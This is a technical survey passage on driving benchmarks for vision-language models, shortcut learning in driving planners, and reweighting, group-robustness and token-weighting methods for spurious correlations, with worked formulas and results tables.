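In *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a larger benchmark, MVDriveBench, with 4,303 questions about 2,418 clips. They gave a VLM only the front video of each candidate clip and kept the clips for which it rated that view insufficient. They generated the questions from all six videos, and people then removed faulty ones. The table compares scores with all six views and with the front view alone, for all questions and for those about what the car should do.

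| Model | All, six views | All, front only | Planning, six views | Planning, front only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 78.8 | 94.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3 | 78.4 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 65.1 | 97.0 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 74.7 | 59.6 | 96.1 | 90.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.2 | 55.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.4 | 52.4 | 97.8 | 98.3 |

A large drop is partly a good sign, because it means the other cameras had affected the model's answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost no accuracy. They may have ignored the other cameras, worked out more from the front view, or guessed well.

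Some of the scores seem to reflect guessing. On questions that test whether a model can follow objects from one camera's view to the next, GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 with all six views and 76.5 with only the front one. Qwen3-VL-30B, Qwen3.5-27B and MiMo-Embodied-7B all scored exactly 14.6 on these questions, which suggests that they gave the same answer nearly every time. If these are yes-or-no questions, always giving the opposite answer would score about 85. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fall from 63.5 to 16.5 could then partly reflect a change in its default answer rather than a loss of information. The benchmark was designed to expose viewpoint bias, but it may also have a strong skew in its answers.

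The planning scores reverse the usual form of task skew. In the CLEVRER videos, most questions tested perception and were easy, while the less common reasoning questions were hard. In MVDriveBench, planning questions are among the easiest to answer from general knowledge, though they look the most demanding. Specialist models for driving and robotics scored between 94.5 and 98.6 on planning with all six views, but averaged 28.1 to 34.0 on questions about how things were moving. Advice such as slowing down and keeping a safe distance is seldom wrong, so a high planning score is weak evidence that a model has understood the scene.

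### Does the stated reasoning affect the path?

Some driving models also plan a path, and many first write an explanation that is supposed to guide it. Song, Huai and colleagues tested whether the explanation does guide the path in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 examples from recordings of real driving. Each example combines camera pictures with text that gives the car's current motion, recent positions and navigation goal. The target output is an explanation written by GPT-4.1, followed by the path the human driver took.

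Song and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different parts left out. The table gives scores out of 100 for the first three seconds of the planned path. The open-loop score compares the path with the human driver's. The closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows the model's plans while other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| What the model had | Open-loop | Closed-loop | Collisions |
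|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, text data and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Pictures and text data | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Text data only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Pictures and reasoning, text data without past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Pictures and reasoning, navigation goal only | 57.7 | 81.3 | 5.27% |
| Pictures and reasoning, no text data | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

The model that saw no pictures and wrote no reasoning did as well as the full model. With at most 2,800 test scenarios, the small differences in collisions between the top three rows could be due to chance. Removing the car's motion and past positions made performance much worse, and the pictures and reasoning did not make up for the loss.

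RL did not change this. When Song and colleagues trained the full model further with GRPO, its scores fell slightly. When they applied GRPO directly to the original Qwen model, it reached an open-loop score of 77.8 with the text data but only 27.8 without, lower than the 31.5 it had scored before training. The reward depended on the accuracy of the planned positions and speeds and on the format of the output, so a good path would have received the same reward whether the explanation before it was right or wrong.

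The most direct evidence that the model's reasoning and its planned path are separate comes from changing the text data but not the pictures. Song and colleagues mirrored the car's past positions, so a car that had come from the left appeared to have come from the right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction, but in some cases the model still explained the original one. They also added a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's real speed, which shifted the end of the planned path by about 8.7 metres.

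Song and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning, but where a car will be in three seconds does depend on its speed, which a still picture doesn't show, so using the speed is reasonable. The shortcut is continuing the car's previous motion when the pictures contain a reason to do something else. They also measured the model's attention, the weights with which it combines earlier parts of its input and output. In the final layer, while the model planned the path, 27.0% of the attention went to the text data, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the pictures. The share for the reasoning is not negligible, but attention shares do not measure how much a part influences the result, so the tests with altered inputs are stronger evidence.

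### What the averages hide about rare events

Suppose that a car is travelling at a steady speed when a child steps into the road, and the human driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared. After three seconds, a plan that simply continued at the old speed would be wrong by

½ × 3 × 3² = 13.5 metres.

If this happened in 1% of the test scenes, it would add only 0.135 metres to the average error. In Song and colleagues' test, the model given pictures and text data was on average 1.02 metres from the human driver's position after three seconds, and the model given text data alone was 0.98 metres away. So either such scenes made up well under 1% of the test, or the model with pictures mostly missed them too. The averages don't show which is true, but the second would be far more worrying.

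Song and colleagues tried to keep rare situations from disappearing by drawing training examples from each of 61 scenario types in proportion to the square root of the type's size. A type that was 100 times rarer than another therefore supplied a tenth as many examples instead of a hundredth. But this weighting doesn't remove the shortcut if the car's recent motion also predicts its path in most examples of the rare types. The examples that conflict with the shortcut are those where the driver departs from that motion because of something in view, and these can be scarce within any type.

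In some rare situations, a driving model needs information that is in neither the current images nor the car's own motion. For example, at a junction where every road has a stop sign, who goes first depends on who arrived first. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory*, point out that models can take in only a few recent frames because images take a lot of computation to process, and they propose written notes as a memory. Training on more examples of such junctions would not help a model much if its input left out the order of arrival.

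Rare viewpoints are just as hard to assess, because GoldenView's results include only two rear-view questions that ask which camera took the picture. Each of the six models got both right or both wrong. A more useful test of the planning models would compare them with and without pictures only at moments when the human driver's path differed sharply from the one the car would have taken by continuing its earlier motion.

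## Reweighting and resampling: how they work and where they fail

Song and colleagues used resampling when they drew rare driving scenarios more often than their share of the recordings. Reweighting changes the loss instead. If example i has loss ℓ_i and weight w_i, training lowers

L_w = (1/n) Σ w_i ℓ_i,

summed over all n examples. On average, drawing an example ten times as often has the same effect as multiplying its loss by 10, although ten ordinary steps and one large step can lead to different networks.

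### Weights that balance the groups

For G groups to count equally, each needs the same total weight. If group g contains n_g examples, then w_g n_g = n / G, so

w_g = n / (G n_g).

With 950 aligned and 50 conflicting examples, each aligned example gets a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 950) = 0.53, and each conflicting example gets a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 50) = 10. Each conflicting example therefore counts 19 times as much as an aligned one.

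The cost is precision, because half of the average now depends on 50 examples. The *effective sample size* measures this:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.526² + 50 × 10²) = 190.

If losses vary equally in both groups, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over 190 examples. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ with equal total weight, the formula reduces to 4n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂). This is always less than four times the size of the smaller group, or 200 here, so collecting more aligned examples would hardly help.

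The problem gets worse when the data is skewed in several ways at once. In the earlier fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, only ten combined a side camera, a reasoning question and the answer "no". Balancing all eight combinations of camera, question type and answer would give each of those ten a weight of 125 and cut the effective sample size to about 467. One wrong label among those ten would then account for 1.25% of the total weight.

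In the two-cue logistic model, only this factor of 19 reduces the shortcut's initial gradient to zero, because the contributions from aligned and conflicting examples cancel out. The intended cue's gradient is still 0.5. As long as the shortcut's weight is zero, the model assigns the right answer the same probability on aligned and conflicting examples, so their contributions keep cancelling out and the model never starts to use the shortcut. It classifies every example correctly after the first step.

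Balancing also helps when the intended cue is right only 90% of the time. Without weights, the best classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two cues disagree. In the weighted data, the shortcut is right half the time and so carries no information about the label, and the best classifier uses only the intended cue. Accuracy on examples where the shortcut is wrong rises from 0% to 90%, but average accuracy on data where the shortcut is still right 95% of the time falls from 95% to 90%.

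### Methods that need only the answers

Group balancing requires someone to label the cue in every training example. Some cheaper methods use only the answers.

Class-balanced weights treat each answer as a group. If both answers are equally common in the two-cue example, every weight is 1 and training doesn't change. In Waterbirds, the weights would be 0.65 for landbirds and 2.15 for waterbirds, but 95% of the weighted waterbirds would still appear against water. Although these weights target rare answers rather than shortcuts, they can still raise worst-group accuracy when the worst group also has a rare answer. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work in which balancing the classes improved it.

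Logit adjustment also corrects for how common each answer is. A logit is the model's raw score for an answer. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, give the adjusted loss as

ln [1 + Σ (P(y′) / P(y)) e^(f_y′ − f_y)],

summed over the wrong answers y′, where f_y is the logit of the right answer and P(y) is its share of the training set. Without the ratio of shares, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. When the right answer is rare, the ratio is large, and the model must give that answer a bigger lead to reach the same loss.

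One can also make the correction after training by dividing each probability by the answer's frequency and rescaling. Suppose that 90% of the training answers are "no" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 30%. The corrected probability is

(0.3 / 0.1) / (0.3 / 0.1 + 0.7 / 0.9) = 0.79.

In the factorisation by Yang and colleagues, balancing the classes removes P(y), the label frequency. It does not change the ratio that links an attribute to the label, so a shortcut based on the camera would remain.

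Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on image sets in which some classes had few examples. Logit adjustment largely corrected the imbalance in the fine-tuning data but not the imbalance inherited from pretraining. It also barely improved the model's features, so most of the benefit came from the classifier on top of them. When the researchers classified images by their nearest neighbours in feature space, accuracy on the rarest classes rose only from 66.1% to 66.4% on one dataset and from 47.9% to 48.8% on another.

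*Focal loss* weights examples by difficulty, multiplying each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.01 for an example at p = 0.9 and 0.81 for one at p = 0.1. In the two-cue model, every example starts at p = 0.5, so all of them get the same factor and the shortcut keeps its initial 8.1-fold advantage. The conflicting examples gain relative weight only after the model has begun to use the shortcut. Focal loss can also emphasise mislabelled examples, because a good model assigns a low probability to a wrong label.

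### Optimising for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested in their 2019 paper on Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the highest group loss:

minimise max_g L_g,

where L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the method gives each group a share q_g of the training objective. At each step, it multiplies a group's share by e^(η L_g), rescales the shares to add up to 1, and updates the model with the new shares. Suppose that two groups start with shares of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 2. With η = 0.1, their shares become 0.45 and 0.55 after one step. If the second group's loss stays high, its share keeps growing.

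Group DRO needs the same group labels as balanced weights, but it responds to difficulty as well as rarity, which matters if a large group is hard or a small one is easy. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling of all groups, 66.4% with ordinary training, and 77.7% with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues argue that equal sampling failed because it overemphasized one rare group at the expense of others. They also prove that some set of fixed weights can match group DRO when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but that such weights may not exist when the loss is not convex, as in neural networks.

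### Finding the conflicting examples from errors

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids labelling the groups in the training set. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited number of passes and collects the examples the model gets wrong. It then repeats these examples several times in the training set and trains a second model. If the first model relies on a shortcut, its errors should include many examples that conflict with that shortcut.

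On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19.1% of its errors. The published proportions imply that just over half of the errors were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer label. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the repeated set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Just Train Twice therefore works partly by correcting label imbalance.

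The first model has to train for the right number of passes. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 worked well, but accuracy fell with too few or too many. A model that trains for long enough fits the exceptions, which leaves no errors to collect. Recomputing the errors every ten passes while training the second model reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1%.

*Learning from Failure*, the method by Nam and colleagues, trains both models together. The first uses a loss that favours easy examples, and the second gives each example the weight

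W = ln p_B / (ln p_B + ln p_D),

where p_B and p_D are the probabilities that the first and second models give to the right answer. If p_D is 0.5, an aligned example with p_B = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.014, and a conflicting one with p_B = 0.05 gets 0.81. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it reached 78.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 86.7% for Just Train Twice.

### Why weights can stop mattering

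All of these weighting methods can lose their effect if training continues long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the networks answered "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the training data this effect had disappeared. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same class weights but different random starts agreed on 78%. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which tends to increase agreement, but the weights evidently made little lasting difference.

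The explanation starts from the fact that a large network can classify every training example correctly. It can then keep lowering the loss by increasing its margins. For a large margin m, the cross-entropy loss is approximately e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight k gives

k e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln k)).

A weight of 19 is equivalent to subtracting ln 19, or 2.9, from the margin, which is a large change when margins are around 3 but negligible when they are around 100. Training a linear model that can separate the classes therefore converges to the same maximum-margin classifier with or without weights. In the two-cue example, this classifier uses only the intended cue, so weights merely speed up learning, but in the digit experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, it used the shortcut.

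Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that a large network prefers the cue that leaves it fewer examples to memorise. Suppose the intended cue is too noisy to classify 10% of the examples. In the set of 950 examples that fit the shortcut and 50 that conflict with it, a network relying on the intended cue would have to memorise 100 examples, but one relying on the shortcut would have to memorise only the 50 conflicting ones. Reweighting the examples does not change these numbers. The paper proves a version of this for a linear model with many noise features, in which the maximum-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong.

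The researchers also trained networks of different widths on CelebA with group-balancing weights. The narrowest network, which could not fit all the training data, had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks wide enough to fit all of it scored below 40%. The wider networks had higher average accuracy, so they would have looked better in an ordinary evaluation.

Later theory qualifies the claim that weights do nothing. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses mathematically how the effect of weights fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the paper finds that when training runs for a finite number of steps, the benefit depends on how the weights affect the margins and how well they match the training data to the target distribution. The effect also depends on the shape of the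 loss. If the loss fell as 1/m, where m is the margin, instead of exponentially, a weight of 19 would act like dividing the margin by 19, and that effect would not shrink as margins grew.

The effect of importance weights can also fade slowly, since margins grow only roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases, the networks with the most extreme weights needed more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so the weights may still matter a great deal in a short run.

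### Early stopping and regularisation

Stopping early keeps the margins small enough for the weights to have an effect. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, works similarly because larger margins then incur a larger penalty. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' influence, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but doesn't penalise large parameters, did not. The drawback is that the same weight of 19 can have a strong or weak effect depending on the size of the penalty.

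Sagawa and colleagues found the same dependence with group DRO. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset and training | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, until all examples fit | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, until all examples fit | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
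| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the average loss, regularisation lowered accuracy on the worst group, because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and misclassified them. With group DRO, it had to learn a rule that worked for every group. According to the paper, group DRO brought no improvement when networks fitted all the training data, but the paper's own results show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds. The L2 penalty was also extreme, at 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, and a stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

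Models tend to do worse on new examples from small groups than on the training examples, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C / √n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

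### Discarding data

Subsampling removes examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. Unlike weighting, it changes how many examples a network has to memorise under each rule. In the earlier illustration, if only 50 aligned examples remain, a network that relies on the intended cue has 10 examples to memorise, while one that relies on the shortcut still has 50.

In the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. The best weighted network, a narrow one trained on all the data, reached 74.4%. Their average accuracies were almost equal, at 88.9% and 88.7%. Balancing Waterbirds leaves 224 of its 4,795 images, which may be enough to adapt a pretrained network but would be too few to train one well from scratch.

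### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier combines the features from the earlier layers into a score for each class. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether the earlier layers still recognise the intended cue when the classifier relies on a shortcut. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds, then tested it with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. Replacing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94% for another network trained without any conflicting examples. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the background had too much influence on their predictions.

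Deep feature reweighting keeps the trained layers fixed and fits a new last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. Only this small set needs group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data and report that reusing training examples works less well. A network that has memorised the exceptions in its training data already classifies them correctly, so they provide little evidence about which features carry over to new images.

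The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain why they could recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images that showed a digit above a second picture, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the examples, a new last layer could recover the other cue almost as well as a network trained on that cue alone. The exception came when the digit always matched the label and the second picture was a photograph of a car or truck, because the network had not learned the photographs well enough. The features can therefore contain the intended cue even when the network's answers ignore it, but this is not guaranteed.

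A network can also lose information before its last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fit the new classifier to features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in what someone has to label and in which examples gain influence.

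| Method | Labels needed besides the answers | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced weights | None | Rare answers |
| Logit adjustment | None | Rare answers |
| Focal loss | None | Difficult examples |
| Group weights or subsampling | Cue in all training examples | Rare combinations of cue and answer, including a known shortcut |
| Group DRO | Cue in all training examples | Groups with high loss |
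| Just Train Twice | Cue in a validation set | Early errors, as a stand-in for a shortcut |
| Last-layer retraining | Cue in a small balanced set | A known shortcut, through the last layer only |

The next table gives the best-known results on Waterbirds and CelebA. These results are old now, since they date from 2019 to 2022 and use ResNet-50, an image network from 2015. The first, second and fourth rows come from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper, and the others from *Just Train Twice* and from Kirichenko and colleagues.

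| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | – | 85.6% | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

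Every method greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but somewhat reduced average accuracy. The ranking of the better methods is less certain. With ordinary training on Waterbirds and the same type of network, worst-group accuracy was 63.7%, 72.6% and 74.9% in the three papers. This 11-point range is larger than the differences between the methods, so tuning details could decide which one ranks first.

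### When the groups are unknown

*Just Train Twice* needs no group labels for training, but it relies on them for validation, so someone still has to know which cue to label. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the worst group fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. About 120 labelled validation images were enough on Waterbirds, but with about 60, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

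Recent comparisons also depend on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests its baselines in a common setting and chooses the final version of each model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well the methods would work if the groups were unknown.

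*SAGE* (2026) sorts methods by the labels they use. On MetaShift, another image dataset, a method called DISC scored 73.5% on the worst group without using group labels, compared with 72.8% for last-layer retraining and 64.6% for Just Train Twice. The 0.7-point gap between DISC and last-layer retraining is within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the worst-group figures for last-layer retraining and Just Train Twice are identical to those in the original papers, so *SAGE* probably copied them rather than rerunning the methods.

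The most demanding recent test is *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), which used only 800 training and 200 validation images for four of its five datasets. The rarest groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it gives little guidance for choosing settings. Retraining the last layer on groups of equal size would leave 8 images per group.

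In these conditions, methods that analyse which features a model uses generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training set, was the most consistent, but Bender helped develop it, so some caution is appropriate. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to a model that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers usually apply it from the start. Their automatic method for finding groups had trouble with complex features and severe imbalance, so it could not fully replace human labels.

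Balancing groups is more difficult when the data contains several shortcuts. Two possible answers and three two-valued cues produce 16 groups to balance. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that groups shrink with each added cue, which makes it harder to tell what to correct.

### Wrong labels and repeated examples

A mislabelled aligned example looks just like a conflicting one. If 5% of the labels are wrong in the set of 950 aligned and 50 conflicting examples, a model that follows the shortcut perfectly will disagree with the recorded label on an average of 47.5 mislabelled aligned examples and 47.5 correctly labelled conflicting ones. Half of its apparent errors are therefore due to wrong labels. If Just Train Twice includes each of these 95 examples 19 times, a third of the new training set will be mislabelled.

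Group labels don't prevent this if they combine the cue with the recorded answer. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" would count as a waterbird on land and receive that group's large weight. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses the two problems together. One of the methods it compares first corrects labels using similar examples, then retrains the last layer.

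Even with correct labels, a network may memorise the few examples it sees most often. Sampling the groups in Waterbirds equally draws each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 21 times per pass, but a typical landbird on land about once every three passes. With group DRO and a strong L2 penalty, test accuracy was still 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) reduces this problem by training the features on one part of the data and the final classifier on another.

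A small group may also include only some of the cases it is supposed to represent. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) considers changes within a group, such as blond men with and without eyeglasses. If all ten side-camera images of pedestrians in a training set were taken in daylight, giving them more weight will not teach a model what pedestrians look like at night.

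### Combinations with no examples

Reweighting cannot help a group with no examples. The formula n / (G n_g) divides by zero, and any other weight would have no loss to multiply. The robot arm's data lacked two of the four pairings of camera and instruction, so the arm could not have learned from reweighting which cue it should follow. Delzer and Bender note that group DRO and last-layer retraining both require examples from every group.

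These examples do not all have to come from the original training set. Kirichenko and colleagues' network had learned to recognise birds without seeing any conflicting examples, so a small balanced set from another source could be enough to correct the last layer. This works only if the features already contain the intended cue.

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to use a language model to supply the missing information. They trained networks on a version of CelebA in which, by their account, every woman had blond hair and no man did. An ordinary network classified 27.7% of non-blond women correctly in the test. When they passed its visual features through a fixed part of a pretrained language model during training and testing, accuracy for this group rose to 53.8%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing between two hair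 colours.

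## Reweighting in the fine-tuning of vision-language models

Developers can weight a VLM's fine-tuning data at three levels: datasets in the training mixture, single examples, and the tokens within an answer, which may number in the hundreds. With a Waterbirds classifier, they can only weight whole images because the model gives one label per image.

### How length divides the training signal

Suppose that a training answer consists of a 200-token explanation and a 5-token final answer. A plain average over tokens gives the explanation 200/205 = 97.6% of the weight and the final answer 2.4%. To choose the shares directly, one can average the loss within each part and then combine the two averages:

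L = λ L_answer + (1 − λ) L_explanation.

With λ = 0.5, each answer token has a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.1 and each explanation token a weight of 0.5/200 = 0.0025. The plain average corresponds to λ = 0.024.

Answer length also affects how much weight each example gets. In a dataset of 900 perception questions with 5-token answers and 100 reasoning questions with 205-token answers, the reasoning questions are 10% of the examples but supply 20,500 of the 25,000 answer tokens, or 82%. Averaging the loss over all tokens therefore reverses the skew in favor of reasoning, while averaging within each example first keeps the reasoning questions at 10%. Dataset weights are similarly ambiguous, since "20% of the mixture" can mean 20% of the examples or of the tokens.

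### When perception is the neglected part

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, tested whether length leaves part of an answer undertrained, using two kinds of puzzle shown as pictures. In graph colouring, the model must colour the nodes of a drawn network with as few colours as possible so that linked nodes differ. In Sudoku, it must complete a grid of handwritten digits. The model first transcribes the picture as a list of links or a grid of numbers, then solves the puzzle in writing.

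This format allows perception and reasoning to be scored separately. Perception accuracy is the share of pictures that the model transcribes without error. To measure reasoning accuracy, the researchers gave the model the correct transcription and checked its solution. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B on 2,000 examples of each puzzle, with reasoning written by a larger language model, and tested them on 500.

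Qwen and InternVL both started near zero on reasoning and perception accuracy. On Sudoku, ordinary SFT raised reasoning accuracy by 43.6 points for Qwen and 44.8 for InternVL, but perception accuracy by only 9.8 and 0.2 points. The transcription made up only 2.5% of the tokens in Sudoku and 2.2% in graph colouring. For Qwen on graph colouring, it contributed 1.3% of the loss but 8.5% of the gradient's size, so a part's share of the tokens is only a rough guide to its influence on training.

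The researchers then applied the formula above, with the transcription in place of the final answer, and tried five values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. Even 0.1 gives the transcription at least four times its usual weight. Higher values improved perception but weakened reasoning, and the share of puzzles solved from the picture was highest at a moderate value. They also tried NGDiff, an existing method that sets the weight afresh for each batch:

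λ = (1/‖g_p‖) / (1/‖g_p‖ + 1/‖g_r‖),

where ‖g_p‖ and ‖g_r‖ are the sizes of the gradients from the perception and reasoning losses. If these are 3 and 1, λ is 0.25, and each part contributes 0.75 to the update. The table shows the share of puzzles solved from the picture.

| Training | Qwen, graphs | InternVL, graphs | Qwen, Sudoku | InternVL, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 9.8% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
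| Best fixed weight | 21.0% | 20.6% | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| NGDiff | 25.0% | 20.6% | 22.0% | 19.0% |

The largest gain, 18.2 points, was on the puzzle where ordinary SFT had solved almost nothing. All the gains over ordinary SFT are too large to come from the choice of 500 test puzzles, but each figure is from a single training run. NGDiff's lead over the best fixed weight is within the margin of error in every column, so its clearest advantage is that it doesn't require a search for λ. The runs made only two passes through the data. Byrd and Lipton found that reweighting has its strongest effect early in training, so the gains might shrink in longer runs.

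This imbalance is the reverse of the task skew in CLEVRER, where perception questions outnumbered reasoning questions. Here, every example needs both skills, but perception receives little training because transcriptions are short. Raising the weight of all reasoning text might help with CLEVRER's skew but would make this imbalance worse. A dataset can have both problems if it contains few reasoning questions and their answers contain few words about the picture.

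The gains were much smaller outside the puzzles. Wu, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen on a general dataset that labels text as perception or reasoning. Compared with ordinary SFT, NGDiff raised accuracy from 61.2% to 64.5% on HallusionBench, which tests for errors about what a picture shows, and from 22.6% to 23.9% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. It made no difference on picture-based mathematics questions from MathVerse.

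### Why token weights failed in reinforcement learning

RL also improved reasoning more than perception, but adding token weights gave worse results than ordinary GRPO. After ordinary GRPO on graph colouring, Qwen transcribed 22.6% of the pictures correctly and solved 18.8% of the puzzles. With token weights at λ = 0.5, it transcribed 2.2% correctly and solved 13.2%.

The weight that GRPO gives to an answer applies to every token in it. If the model transcribes a Sudoku grid perfectly and then makes a mistake in solving it, training makes the correct transcription less likely too. A larger weight on the transcription amplifies this misleading signal. Wu, Lin and colleagues found that the reward correlated only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception, compared with 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning.

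They therefore changed the reward to

R = α a_p + (1 − α) a,

where a_p is 1 for a perfect transcription and 0 otherwise, and a does the same for the solution. With the best α above zero, this improved three of the four combinations of model and puzzle by 2.0 to 6.0 points and lowered the fourth by 1.6. The 6-point gain took Qwen from 50.6% to 56.6% on Sudoku. Five repeated runs with α = 0.8 averaged 54.7%, so a typical gain there may be closer to 4 points.

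Most datasets contain no correct transcription to compare with. Qwen solved 22.4% of the graph puzzles when the researchers used the correct transcription, and 21.0% when they instead used one written by Gemini 3 Flash.

### Shifting weight from the reasoning to the answer

Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Thinking*, divide the text at a different point, between the reasoning and the final answer. They cite a dataset in which the reasoning is on average 150 times as long as the answer. Their method, SCALe, averages the loss within each part. It keeps the answer's weight at 1 and lowers the reasoning's weight from 1 to 0.5 during training:

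w(t) = 0.5 + 0.25 (1 + cos(πt/T)),

where t is the current step and T the total number. The idea is that the model should first learn to reason in an orderly way and then concentrate on answering correctly.

The answer's share of the total weight therefore rises from 50% to 67%. If all tokens were averaged together and the reasoning were 150 times as long as the answer, that share would be 0.7%, so most of the shift comes from averaging the two parts separately, before the schedule begins. The effect on accuracy was small. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 85.0% with ordinary SFT, 85.2% with separate averages and fixed weights, and 85.5% with the full schedule. On IconQA, which asks about simple diagrams, the scores were 71.4%, 71.6% and 71.9%.

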